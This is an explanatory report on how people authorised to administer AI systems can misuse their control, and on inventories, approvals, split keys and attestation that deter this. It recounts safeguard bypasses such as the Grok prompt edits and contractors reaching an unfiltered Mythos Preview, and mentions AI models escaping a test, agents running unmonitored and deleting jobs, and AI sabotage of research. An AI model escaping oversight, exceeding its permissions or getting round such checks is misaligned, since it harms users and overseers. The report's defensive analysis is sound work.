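# Misuse of AI systems by the people authorised to administer them, and how it can be deterred

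## What administrative control over an AI system is, and how it can be misused

Administrative control over an AI system is the power to change what the system may do, rather than just use it. People with this power can rewrite the system's instructions, exempt someone from its filters, connect it to a new database, turn off its logging, or give a colleague a version without safeguards. These people, the system's operators, may work for the company that developed it or for a customer that runs it. An operator may be a chief executive, a contractor or an IT administrator in a town hall. Most of what operators do is routine. Misuse occurs when someone who was properly given this power uses it for a purpose it was not granted for.

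A constraint is anything that limits what the system does, and a constraint change is any act that adds, loosens, suspends or removes one. For example, a public agency might run an AI assistant for its caseworkers, with 12 administrators who make 1,000 constraint changes a year, or about 83 each. Fifty of these are high-risk, roughly one a week for the whole team. An administrator who wanted to abuse the position might need only one change, and it could look much like the other 999. The agency can't forbid constraint changes, because its work depends on them. It can make them visible, but it is hard to know how much that would deter misuse while administrators can still make the changes.

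### The layers of constraint

Training is the deepest layer. The developer trains a model to decline certain requests, and the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) store this behaviour, so every copy has it. Anthropic trains its Claude models on human feedback and a constitution, which is a written set of ethical principles. Customers normally can't change this layer, though some developers let them fine-tune a model, which means training it a little further on their own examples. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), the company screens fine-tuning data for harmful material and tests whether the model still refuses as it was trained to. It turns those checks off only in a few low-risk cases, which it negotiates individually.

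Filters are programs separate from the model, called classifiers, that check its inputs and outputs and block what the developer has prohibited. A developer can therefore offer the same model with different filters. According to the blog ai.rud.is (2026), Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights, but Fable 5 has broader filter coverage. The developer normally sets the filters and decides who is exempt. Much of the protection against misuse comes from these filters. Anthropic wrote in February that widely known tricks get around the trained refusals of most AI models that lack them.

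The standing instructions, or system prompt, sit above these. They are text that the software places before every request. Whoever builds the service writes the system prompt, so the agency writes the one for its own assistant. Changing it takes no more skill than writing a sentence. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) points out that an employee free to edit the system prompt could tell the system always to act in that employee's interest. It mentions a related case in which the chatbot Grok was instructed to ignore certain sources.

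Tool permissions determine which files the system can read, which it can alter, and whether it can run programs or send messages without a person's approval. The IT staff of the organisation that runs the system usually set these permissions, much as they would for a new employee.

Finally, monitoring means recording what the system and its users do, and having people or other models inspect the record. Security staff at the developer and at the customer usually run it, each over their own logs. Monitoring counts as a constraint even though inspection after the fact blocks nothing, because more can happen unnoticed when it is switched off. A classifier that runs afterwards can also be more accurate than a filter, because it can use more time and computing power. Even so, Anthropic has cut back this kind of monitoring in its defences against chemical and biological misuse, because staff could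 not act on enough of what it found.

The agency's administrators control the instructions, the permissions and the agency's own logs, but have no say over training. Suppose their contract also lets them exempt individual accounts from one of the developer's filters.

### Internal deployment and helpful-only models

Developers deliberately make some of these layers thinner for internal use. Stix and colleagues define internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. Developers do this to test a model before selling it, to speed up their own research and programming, and sometimes because they don't want the model in wide circulation. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before launching it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic used Mythos Preview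 internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. Some models are never released. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes one that appears to be more powerful than Anthropic's top model.

A helpful-only model is a version of an AI model without trained refusals. Testers need one to measure, for example, how much a model could help someone build a biological weapon, because refusals would hide the model's capabilities. Anthropic makes a helpful-only variant of each production model it tests, to estimate the worst that could happen if a thief took the weights or a user found a very effective way to bypass its refusals. Its staff also use these variants to produce training data for filters and to simulate users with dangerous knowledge in automated audits.

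According to the February report, the helpful-only version of Claude Opus 4.6 almost never refused, and rarely did so even when the system prompt told it to. When testers asked it to grade the conduct of other models, it was also much more tolerant of cooperation with harmful requests. The layers are therefore linked, since removing the trained refusals also weakens the standing instructions, and would weaken monitoring if anyone used the variant as a monitor (Anthropic says it generally does not). When Anthropic lightly retrained one model to refuse less in classified government work, the model in some cases also went along with kinds of misuse the company had not meant to allow.

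Turning off a filter is different because it leaves the trained refusals in place. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company reduces the cyber safeguards on models used by outside evaluators of hacking ability and some early partners, so that they can measure the models accurately and do defensive work.

As a result, a fair number of people have access, for good reasons, to a system that will do things the public version won't. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* lists the possibility that such people might misuse it among the biggest worries about internal deployment. Nobody outside the companies can say with much confidence how common such misuse is.

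### Authorised misuse and its neighbours

Authorised misuse is the use of properly granted administrative control for a purpose it was not granted for. Suppose the agency's filter blocks requests to compile a profile of a named citizen, but administrators may exempt fraud investigators, who need such profiles. An administrator commits authorised misuse if they use this power to exempt their own account and profile a former partner.

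Personnel security, the older discipline of managing the risk from trusted staff, has long used a similar idea. For years the British government's authority in the field defined an insider as someone who exploits, or intends to exploit, "their legitimate access to an organisation's assets for unauthorised purposes". *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) records that in 2023 it switched to a definition that covers everyone with authorised access, harmful or not. American official definitions are broad in another way, because they include harm that an insider does unwittingly, through carelessness or mistake (*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, 2026). Authorised misuse is narrower than either, because it depends on the person's purpose. So if the agency grants the power "to exempt accounts" without recording what the power is for, an offender can always argue that the exemption was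 part of the job.

If an outsider stole the administrator's password and made the same exemption, the log entry would be identical, but the outsider would have no right to that access, and a stronger login might have kept them out. Anthropic lists two ways to exploit a filter exemption: stealing a trusted customer's access key and getting approved as a trusted customer. The second is harder to classify, because someone who wins approval by deceit has real access that was dishonestly obtained. People who work for a company can also gain unauthorised access to its systems. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) mentions contractors who exploited a flaw to obtain a key. Their access was unauthorised because nobody had granted them that key.

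A user who tricks the model does not change its constraints. For example, a claimant might get an answer to a forbidden request by presenting it as a scene from a novel. The constraint is still in force, and because the agency's administrators changed nothing, even a complete record of their changes would not show the incident.

Harm that an AI system does on its own initiative also falls outside authorised misuse. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's models escaped a test and broke into another company's database. People had removed the guardrails, but they did so for a legitimate test. Delaney and colleagues treat this threat separately from insiders, although they ask about means, motive and opportunity in both cases. To judge a model's motive, a developer runs behavioural tests and inspects the model's internals, while for staff it relies on vetting and records of past violations.

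Deliberate misuse is hardest to distinguish from honest error. The same article in The Next Web describes how a flag meant only for internal use switched off Anthropic's bioweapon filters on the platforms where contractors rate its models, and left them off for eleven months. Somebody could have set such a flag on purpose, and the configuration would have looked the same. Only the reason would have differed, and others may never learn it unless the organisation asks for it at the time. Some protections work only against error. Anthropic, for example, is building controls to stop its employees from *accidentally* running AI agents with weaker safeguards. Such controls should catch careless mistakes, but they may do little to stop someone who is authorised to weaken the safeguards and intends to.

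### Selective removal

An operator who wants to misuse a constraint change rarely needs to lift the constraint for everyone. Selective removal means lifting it only for chosen people, tasks or times, and is normal practice in itself. In February 2026, one life sciences company could use up to 10,000 exemptions from Anthropic's filters, and a few hundred other users also had exemptions. Since November 2025, Anthropic has granted exemptions to individuals within large organisations instead of exempting the whole organisation. This leaves fewer people unfiltered but requires many more separate decisions, any of which could be a misuse.

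When a filter fails for everyone, people notice quickly, because users get answers where they expected refusals and testers' prompts are not blocked. Anthropic regularly sends identical test prompts through each cloud platform that carries its models and checks that the same content is blocked on all of them. This test will reveal a filter that is down on one platform, but not an exemption for a single account, because the test prompts are sent from a different account, where the filter still works. The people who benefit from the exemption can see the difference, but they have the least reason to report it.

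Random checks can miss a filter that is switched off for only a few requests. Suppose an auditor draws 100 of the agency's requests at random and checks whether the filter ran on each. If the filter is off for everyone, the first request checked will reveal it. If it is off for one request in 1,000, the chance that all 100 draws miss it is 0.999^100, or about 90 per cent. The auditor would need roughly 3,000 draws for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one unfiltered request.

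That calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the unfiltered requests are among those available for review. In Anthropic's case they were not, because the flag that disabled the filters also disabled the logging. The traffic therefore reached no review mechanism, and finding it later meant going back to the raw transcripts. Monthly inspections of the settings would also miss an exemption that lasted one afternoon between them, unless something recorded the change itself.

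### Why access control does not settle the matter

Logins verify who someone is, and permissions determine what they may do. The administrator who profiled a former partner passes both checks, because the login is genuine and the job includes the right to exempt accounts. A permissions table doesn't record the purpose of an action, and if the exemption form requires a reason, the administrator can invent one.

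Martin and Mercer note other advantages that insiders have over outside attackers. Insiders understand the organisation and its security regime, and they may have authority over others, which is a particular problem when the offender is a leader. In February Anthropic judged that most attackers would find it hard to steal the weights of its better-protected models, but it expressly excluded sophisticated insiders from that judgement.

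Access control still limits how many people could commit the misuse, which is why Delaney and colleagues want developers to tell regulators how many staff and contractors have each kind of access, including access to helpful-only models. But the number can't fall to zero while the work still needs doing. If the agency cut its 12 administrators to four, it would have fewer possible offenders, but each would make 250 changes a year, with fewer colleagues who could recognise a strange one.

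### Prevention, detection and deterrence

Prevention makes an act impossible. For example, the agency could use software that rejects any attempt by administrators to exempt their own accounts. This would not stop similar acts, such as exempting a friend's account.

Detection means finding out that misuse has happened. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator thezvi (2026) quotes the company's aim of keeping logs of all critical AI development and using AI to search them for concerning behaviour by insiders, human or AI.

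Deterrence works by leading people to choose not to try to misuse a system. Delaney and colleagues therefore classify it under motive, and classify access controls and monitoring under opportunity. They add that even world-class personnel security can't eliminate the risk, and that foreign agents are especially hard to catch.

One measure can both detect misuse and deter it. Suppose that whenever an administrator exempts an account, the agency's software notifies the other 11. The notice does not prevent misuse, because the exemption takes effect at once. It helps detect misuse if one of the 11 reads it and asks why a colleague's friend needs to profile citizens. It helps deter misuse if the administrator knew beforehand that the notice would go out and expected somebody to follow it up. Either effect can occur without the other. If the agency sent the notices in secret, it might catch the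 offender but could not have discouraged the offence. Notices that everybody knew about but nobody read might discourage people for a while, until the administrators realised that nobody was following them up.

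## Listing the powers to lift constraints and the people who hold them

An organisation does better to list the powers to lift constraints first, and then the people who hold them. Most organisations can produce a list of their administrators, but it leaves out what each of them can change and anyone who can lift a constraint without holding the title. For each power, the organisation writes down who holds it, how long a change lasts, whom the change affects and what trace it leaves.

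A change that lasts for months gives an offender more time to exploit it, but also gives a reviewer more chances to find it. People are less likely to notice a change to one account than a change that affects everyone. It also matters where the record of the change is kept and whether the person who made the change can alter that record.

### The agency's inventory

The invented agency pays benefits. Its 400 caseworkers use the AI assistant to look up claimants' records, check rules and draft letters. Eight of the 12 administrators are staff engineers, and three are contractors from an IT supplier. The other is the head of digital services, who set up the assistant and still has an administrator account.

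| Power | Who holds it | Changes a year (high-risk) | How long a change lasts | Whom it affects | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the standing instructions | All 12 administrators | 600 (5) | Until the next edit | All caseworkers and their claimants | Current text and date of last edit, but no earlier versions |
| Change tool permissions | All 12 administrators | 360 (5) | Until someone reverses it | One team or everyone | Entry in the IT department's permissions log |
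| Exempt an account from the profiling filter | All 12 administrators | 30 (30) | Until someone removes it | One account, and every citizen its user looks up | Entry on the settings page and in the developer's records |
| Change monitoring | All 12 administrators | 10 (10) | Until someone restores it, though the missing records never come back | Everyone whose requests go unrecorded | Entry in the agency's log, if the log is still running |
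| Retrain the model | The developer's staff | None by the agency | The life of that model version | Every customer | New version number |
| Open a helpful-only model | The developer's staff | None by the agency | As long as the access lasts | Anyone the user chooses to target | Nothing the agency can see |
| Appoint an administrator | The head of digital services | 2 (not constraint changes) | Until someone closes the account | Potentially everyone | An email to the IT department |

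The agency treats 50 items as high-risk: every filter exemption, every change to monitoring, the few edits that alter what the assistant must refuse, and the few permissions that let it change or send personal records without a caseworker's approval. The other 950 are things like a corrected phone number in the instructions or a new starter's access to the rulebook.

The table already shows two problems. All 12 people hold all four of the agency's powers, probably because nobody ever divided them up. Exemptions also have no end date, so they accumulate. If the agency granted 30 a year and removed none, it would have 90 exempt accounts after three years, though it might employ only 40 fraud investigators.

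Old settings can cause trouble without anyone intending harm. thezvi recounts a case from Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report in which an employee whose AI use was not monitored asked an AI agent to start other agents on a computer cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of instructions left over from earlier work, the new agents skipped the usual permission checks and ran unmonitored. Staff noticed only because an agent deleted other people's jobs, apparently by accident. An inventory recording when and why each instruction was set would have given someone a reason to remove the leftover ones.

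### Access that was on nobody's list

The names in the second column should come from the system's accounts and access keys, because people forget what access they have given out. A key is a string of characters that lets a program use a model, and it generally works for whoever has it, so someone can hold a power that no manager gave them.

This happened at Anthropic in 2026. The company hires contractors through outside data-labelling firms to rate its models' answers. According to Anthropic's account, reported by The Next Web, a few of these contractors exploited a flaw to obtain a key and used models outside their assigned work. One was Mythos Preview, among Anthropic's most capable models, which ran without the filters that block help with biological weapons. The route stayed open for several weeks, and Mythos Preview was accessible for about two of them. An outside tip alerted Anthropic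 in April, and it contained the access within 90 minutes and closed the route the same day. The company said that nobody took model weights, reached customer data or breached its core networks.

Anthropic also reviewed the logs and judged the risk to be low. The commentator thezvi agreed that the contractors were unlikely to have worked on biological weapons. Thezvi's greater worry, which is not a finding, was distillation (training another model on the first one's outputs).

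The press had reported something similar in April. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported, citing an unnamed source and documents, that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day Anthropic announced it. Fortune (2026) added that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and SiliconANGLE (2026) wrote that the group had reportedly used that person's credentials to get in. Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor, and said it saw no sign of activity beyond that vendor.

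These are probably two accounts of one incident. The month, the model and the vendor connection all fit, and the announcement came exactly two weeks before Bloomberg's story. If so, the access also spread to people who had no work to do for Anthropic.

An inventory based on job descriptions would have listed these contractors as people who rate answers and missed that they could use an unfiltered model. Anthropic later acknowledged that its February risk report had not considered the platforms on which contractors work as a source of risk, although about 50,000 people had access to them. A mistaken exemption flag had switched off the filters on these same platforms.

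### Means, motive and opportunity

Twelve names are easy to consider one at a time, but a large developer might have thousands. The people on the list also don't all pose the same risk. Delaney and colleagues suggest judging each person's risk by means, motive and opportunity. They wrote for AI developers that must report to regulators on catastrophic risks, such as an employee using an internal model to build a weapon, but the same criteria work for smaller harms.

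A person's means are their skills and resources plus whatever help the model adds. To assess these means, a developer can run experiments that compare what people achieve with the internal model and with public ones. It can also test whether the model refuses clearly harmful instructions from the developer's authorised staff.

Motive is whether the person is inclined to cause harm, perhaps out of a grievance, for an ideology or on behalf of a foreign state. The evidence includes background checks, the number of people the company's insider-risk staff have flagged, and breaches of security rules, even where nobody established bad intent.

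Opportunity is the chance to do harm undetected. Besides asking how many people have each kind of access, Delaney and colleagues ask how much activity is logged and whether any rules require several people to approve a sensitive operation. They also want penetration tests where the testers act as insiders, including insiders backed by a foreign intelligence service.

Harm requires all three, so a developer could in principle demonstrate safety by showing that one is missing. Delaney and colleagues advise against relying on just one. Arguments that people lack the means are the most likely to fail over time, because models keep getting more capable. Arguments about opportunity are strongest when the developer regularly tests its controls by attacking them.

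A junior engineer at the agency has the means to misuse the system, as does almost anyone on the team, because exempting an account takes a few clicks and rewriting an instruction takes a sentence. At a developer, a junior employee with a helpful-only model might also gain expertise that they could not have acquired alone. Motive is difficult to judge, since a background check at hiring can't anticipate a divorce or a debt three years later. All 12 people on the team hold the same powers, so the engineer formally has as much opportunity as anyone, but senior colleagues are likely to look over a junior's work and feel free to ask about it, which reduces that opportunity in practice.

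One of the three contractors would have the same means, but the agency knows less about this person's motives because the supplier did the vetting. Relying on a supplier's vetting can be a serious weakness. Outside vendors vetted the workers on Anthropic's rating platforms, and Anthropic concluded that many of these vendors had no screening that could stop even people seeking chemical or biological weapons. The Next Web reports that Anthropic believes such a person could probably have got a job at one of the vendors before April 2026. The contractor's opportunity may also outlast the work if the supplier moves the person to another client and nobody tells the agency to close the account.

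The head of digital services may no longer know how to use the settings page, but can ask the junior engineer to make the change, and the log would then show the engineer's name. An executive also has motives that the others lack, such as wanting to know which caseworkers have been talking to a journalist, or wanting the assistant to describe the agency's record favourably. The executive has the best opportunity of the three, since few subordinates will question the request and any report of misuse may go to the executive.

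For the agency, then, the three hardly differ in means, and it can't see motive well in any of them. The differences it can act on are mostly in opportunity, which is greater for those with less technical skill. The inventory therefore needs another column for the people who can order a change without making it themselves.

A complete inventory would also help an offender, because it would show whom to bribe or whose password to steal. Delaney and colleagues recommend that developers send details of their insider safeguards to regulators in a confidential annex. The agency could likewise share its full inventory with its auditors and publish only the list of powers.

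### The changes to Grok's prompt

The best-known public cases involve changing the system prompt, the least technical power on the list. Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into the social network X. Twice in 2025, someone changed its system prompt in a way that xAI later disowned.

*xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) describes the first incident. In February, users of X found a new line in Grok's prompt, which xAI let them read. The line told Grok to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed the change and said an employee had made it without asking for confirmation, thinking it would help. In a separate post, he added that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet "fully absorbed xAI's culture". Babuschkin also said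 that xAI reversed the change as soon as people pointed it out, that Musk was never involved, and that the episode showed the system was working as it should.

The second change was much more noticeable. On 14 May, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* gives examples, including questions about a baseball player's salary and how often HBO had renamed its streaming service. Users posted the replies, and the broadcaster CNBC reproduced the behaviour.

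According to an xAI explanation that VentureBeat reprinted, an "unauthorized modification" at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, against xAI's policies and values. The company admitted that its review process for prompt changes "was circumvented". It promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where the public could comment on every change, to add checks so that employees could not modify the prompt without review, and to set up a team to watch around the clock for bad answers.

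xAI did not name the person responsible, explain how the change had got past review, or disclose what happened to the staff involved. Others filled the gap with guesses. VentureBeat considered a political stunt, a disgruntled employee and an experiment gone wrong, and could not tell which it was. It also pointed out that Musk had earlier amplified similar claims about South Africa. A journalist even asked Grok whether Musk had done it, and Grok replied that this was unlikely. None of this is evidence of who made the change. A chatbot has no special knowledge of its maker's internal investigation, so its reply that a "rogue employee" was to blame doesn't count for much either.

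It isn't clear that either case was misuse by an authorised person. If Babuschkin's account is right, the February employee misjudged what the company wanted and didn't check. The person in the May case may have been entitled to edit the prompt but not to skip the review, which would make the edit a misuse of a power they held. If they weren't entitled to edit it, the incident was closer to a break-in.

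xAI's written rules did not reliably show who could change the prompt. In February one employee could change it alone. By May there was a review process, but someone could get around it. In a case like this, an organisation that bases its inventory on its policy documents would write "two people, after review" when the correct entry was "one person". It has to check what the software lets people do, preferably by having someone test it.

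People discovered the May change because it produced strange answers. They discovered the February change by reading the instruction, and might otherwise have missed it, because it is hard to notice that sources are missing from an answer. The May change might also have lasted longer if the instruction had applied only to questions about South Africa. Only the second of xAI's three promises would make such a change harder to carry out. The monitoring team would help to catch changes that produce odd answers, and publishing the prompt could expose less noticeable changes, provided that the published prompt is the one in use.

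Risk reporting can easily miss changes like these. Delaney and colleagues class a system prompt update as a minor change, which does not by itself require a new risk report. That is sensible for catastrophic risks, since developers edit prompts constantly. But the xAI incident consisted entirely of such an edit, and a regulator who relied on these reports alone might not hear of it until the next quarter. The agency has the same problem with the 595 prompt edits it treats as routine, because somebody has to read an edit to know whether its wording makes it high-risk.

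### Basic and sophisticated insiders

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) also ranked insiders, but only by their access to the systems that process model weights. It classed insiders as basic if they had no access, permanent or temporary, and as sophisticated if they had permanent access or could request it for a limited time. The word "sophisticated" is misleading here because it doesn't refer to skill. Even a careless new engineer counted as sophisticated if they had this access.

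The distinction was part of the ASL-3 Security Standard, a set of protections against theft of the weights of models that might help people make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic promised robust controls against basic insiders but excluded sophisticated insiders and those whom a state had recruited or coerced. Before May 2025, it had expressly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

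Anthropic gave its reasons in a changelog that is still included in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Its main fear about weapons was that large numbers of people would get access to a model without safeguards. It thought this more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a trick that reliably defeats a model's safeguards, than through theft. Few employees would be able to steal the weights, so it thought they added little to the risk. Its other concern was that AI systems would sabotage research on their own initiative, which doesn't generally depend on theft.

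In 2025, Anthropic argued that protection against sophisticated insiders was unnecessary. Nine months later, it wrote in its February 2026 risk report (quoted by Delaney and colleagues) that such protection would take security investments "beyond what we've currently achieved". Both claims can be true, but the second is much less comforting. The first also has a weakness, because the number of possible thieves may matter less than Anthropic suggested. One thief is enough to give many people a copy of the model without the developer's safeguards.

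In October 2024, the company described plans to make such theft harder by replacing permanent access to the weights with temporary access. An employee would need a hardware security device, a stated justification and another employee's approval. Anthropic (2026) still lists these controls. They are an improvement, but they would not have moved anyone from one category to the other, because a person who could request temporary access still counted as sophisticated.

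The bigger difficulty for an inventory of constraints is that the division concerns only the weights. An employee who could exempt thousands of users from the filters, but had no access to systems that process weights, would have counted as a basic insider. Controls against theft would do little to stop that person. The agency's administrators have no access to the weights either, but they can still do considerable harm.

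Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, no longer makes the distinction, and the exclusion now appears only in the changelog. The policy now has a much more demanding standard, which recommends that developers make a strong case that even malicious insiders "with maximal levels of access" would not gain significant help in causing a catastrophe. This case has to cover internal tools with fewer restrictions than the public products, and people who modify models without permission. Developers would probably need controls or monitoring that restrict everyone, including the chief executive.

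That is close to what someone worried about authorised misuse would ask for. But it is a recommendation to the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following it alone. It also applies only once AI can replace a developer's researchers or has dramatically accelerated AI progress, and in August Anthropic judged that it had not reached that threshold. For that stage, the company itself plans to keep a log of all critical development work and have AI search it, but thezvi reports that in August its after-the-fact monitoring still didn't cover all employees.

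### How often it happens

Nobody can work out a rate of misuse from the public record. It contains a few incidents such as these, at two companies, and most of the details come from those companies. The accounts don't include the number of prompt changes xAI made in 2025, or the number of contractors who could have found the same key and did not.

The known cases are also a skewed sample. Users of X spotted both changes to Grok, and an outsider tipped off Anthropic. Incidents that a company finds and deals with quietly may never become public, and those that nobody finds will not. Delaney and colleagues want developers to report confidentially to regulators how many people they flag as possible insider risks, so the public might not see those figures even if every developer complied.

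The agency's own record would not settle the matter quickly either. Suppose it makes about 50 high-risk changes a year, one in 50 is misuse on average, and a perfect reviewer examines them all. The chance of a year with no misuse is 0.98^50, or about 36 per cent, so a clean year would not show that the agency has no problem.

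## Deciding which changes to block and which to allow but expose

Once an organisation knows which powers exist, it can decide for each one whether to make a change impossible or to allow it and make it visible. If the agency blocked everything dangerous, its fraud investigators couldn't do their jobs. If it only exposed changes, some citizens would come to harm before anyone read the record. Four questions, taken in order, settle most cases:

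1. How bad is the worst result? If it is minor, allow the change and record it.
2. Can the agency undo the harm? If it can do so fully and at a bearable cost, allow the change and expose it.
3. Would the harm come faster than anyone could detect it and respond? If not, allow the change and expose it, because a reviewer can step in.
4. How often does somebody legitimately need the change? If almost never, block it. If often, block the parts that nobody needs and put limits, or a second person's approval, on the rest.

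The second question is whether the harm from a change can be undone. An administrator can switch a filter back on with one click, but that doesn't help someone whose violent former partner has already read their address. *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026) describes an extreme case, in which a developer can't recall a model whose weights it has published, although it can restrict or withdraw one that it hosts.

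Frequency comes last so that convenience alone can't excuse a change that could ruin someone's life. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (Ahn, 2026) proposes a similar order for judging uses of AI, excluding those that fail a minimum standard of rights before comparing the rest. Ahn has not tested the scheme in practice.

### Comparing the speed of harm with the speed of detection

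If someone reviews the agency's changes once a week and misses nothing, a change made at a random time waits up to seven days for review, and 3.5 days on average.

An administrator might take an hour to look up a former partner. If reviews are weekly, the chance that one falls within that hour is one in 168, so exposure will almost never stop the harm. It can still deter the administrator, who may expect the review to identify them.

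If the harm builds up over a month, exposure can both deter misuse and limit the damage. Suppose an administrator instructs the assistant not to mention a hardship payment, and claimants lose money steadily for 30 days. On average, the review takes place after about 12 per cent of the harm has happened. If the agency needs two more days to investigate and reverse the edit, the figure rises to 18 per cent.

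These averages slightly understate the delay, because offenders don't act at random moments. Anyone who knows the review is on Monday morning can wait until Monday afternoon. It is safer to compare the harm with the longest possible delay, which here is nine days.

Even a daily review would interrupt the one-hour harm only one time in 24. To interrupt it reliably, the agency would need an instant alert and somebody ready to act within minutes, day or night. Some organisations do work like this. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for protecting AI developers against the most capable states. It borrows American rules for secure facilities, which require a response to an alarm within 15 minutes if secret material is locked in approved containers and within five if it is lying open, presumably because the container would delay an intruder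 for the other ten minutes.

The other approach is to slow the harm down. Thiergart and colleagues want hardware that caps how much data can leave the systems holding a model's weights, so that theft would take too long to be practical even if nobody noticed it. If the weights filled two terabytes and the cap was two gigabytes a day, copying them out would take about 1,000 days. The agency could similarly limit each exempt account to profiling 20 citizens a day. Profiling 100,000 claimants from one account would then take almost 14 years, but the cap would not stop someone from profiling a single former partner.

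### Five powers at the agency

| Power | Worst result | Can the agency undo it? | Faster than a weekly review? | Legitimate changes a year | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the standing instructions | Claimants miss payments they are entitled to | Mostly, with back payments | Usually not | 600 | Allow and expose |
| Change tool permissions | The assistant sends out thousands of personal records overnight | No | Yes | 360 | Block bulk sending without a caseworker's approval, expose the rest |
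| Exempt an account from the profiling filter | Someone tracks down a former partner | No | Yes | 30 | Allow for fraud investigators only, with an end date and a second approval |
| Change monitoring | Other misuse leaves no record | No | Yes | 10 | Block switching it off, expose other changes |
| Appoint an administrator | An accomplice gains the four powers above | Only in part | Yes | 2 | Block anyone from doing it alone |

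The filter exemption is the hardest of the five changes to decide on. Its worst result is severe, permanent and quick, which is a reason to block it, but fraud investigators need about 30 exemptions a year. Restricting exemptions to investigators' accounts removes the simplest abuse, but it doesn't stop an investigator from looking up a former partner, or an administrator from persuading an investigator to do so.

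The decision about monitoring is easier, since hardly anyone needs the assistant to run unrecorded. The agency could have the assistant stop working whenever logging stops. Maintenance would then cause a few short outages a year, which seems acceptable. Changes to the standing instructions face the lightest restrictions, but some edits can do harm faster than others. An edit that told the assistant to reveal claimants' addresses would need the same treatment as the exemptions.

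### Not creating a helpful-only model

The surest way to stop people misusing a dangerous version of a model is never to make one. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how a small group could use AI to seize power, suggests that developers could avoid training models without guardrails. It also concedes that this leaves a large gap, because any fine-tuning might produce a model that ignores its original rules, and technical staff fine-tune models all the time in their research. A ban on one named model would therefore also need controls on who can retrain the others.

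The ban would also take away developers' way of measuring what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. How much they would lose depends on how good the helpful-only models are. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* found that some existing ones still refuse certain requests, others behave badly in ways unrelated to their training, and most are sycophantic and hard to steer. A test that uses such a model may misjudge the danger. But the study also found that better training reduces these faults, so its results are as much a reason to improve helpful-only models as to abandon them.

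Developers can also remove dangerous knowledge from a model instead of relying on refusals. According to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), early research suggests that filtering material about biological weapons out of the training data makes a model less likely to give harmful answers. An insider who stripped out the refusals would then gain less. This works for a narrow subject such as weapons, but it can't help the agency, because its assistant needs to know about citizens to be useful.

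A ban also can't stop insiders from using open-weight models that don't refuse, which anyone can already download. Michigan Public notes that the gap between these and the best closed models may matter in areas such as cybersecurity, so it is still worth keeping insiders from using a developer's own unguarded model for those purposes.

### Splitting a key among several holders

Some powers have to exist, but an organisation can lock each one behind a cryptographic key and divide the key among several people so that no single holder can use it.

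In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to split a key among several people so that no one person can recover it alone. Suppose the key is the number 7 and an agency wants any two of three people to be able to recover it. The agency draws a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 3x, and gives each person one point on the line: (1, 10), (2, 13) or (3, 16). Any two people can draw the line through their points and read off the 7. One person alone learns nothing, because a line through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. Real systems apply the same idea with enormous numbers and a form of arithmetic that wraps around. If one person is ill or loses their point, the other two can still recover the key.

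A key split among several holders is vulnerable when they put it back together, because whoever controls the computer they use could keep a copy. Some systems avoid this by having each holder produce part of a digital signature, so the whole key never exists in one place.

Thiergart and colleagues would accept either split keys or approval software for operations on model weights that need two people. The difference matters for authorised misuse because approval software has an administrator, who may be able to change the rule from two people to one, whereas a split key has no such setting. The agency could split the key for appointing administrators, giving one share each to the head of digital services, the internal auditor and the personnel department. It makes only two appointments a year, so the inconvenience would be small.

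### Servers that administrators can't enter

A split key controls who may start something, but not what administrators can do to a running system. The best-documented attempt to limit that is Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, introduced in 2024 to handle AI requests too complex for a phone. Apple set out to build servers on which its own staff couldn't read users' data, even while fixing an outage.

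Before a phone sends anything, it checks the server's software through a procedure called remote attestation. Hardware in the server computes and signs a fingerprint of the installed software, and the fingerprint changes if anyone alters that software. The phone compares the fingerprint with a public log of Apple's releases and encrypts its request so that only servers whose software matches a release can read it.

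The server runs only code that Apple has signed, and nobody can add code while it is running. Apple left out the usual debugging tools and the remote shell, which administrators normally use to type commands into a distant machine. Staff see a fixed set of measurements instead of general logs. The server deletes each user's data after replying, and throws away the encryption keys for its storage whenever it restarts.

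Apple also tried to stop anyone from singling out a user, which is directly relevant to selective removal. Requests don't identify the user and pass through a relay run by another company, so an insider who compromised one server could not steer a particular person's requests to it. The insider would have to attack the whole system, which others would be more likely to notice.

Apple logs the fingerprint of each release at once but allows itself up to 90 days to publish the software, so outside researchers may not be able to inspect a harmful release until after it has done damage. The software can also contain mistakes. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that one researcher earned $150,000 for finding a flaw in the system.

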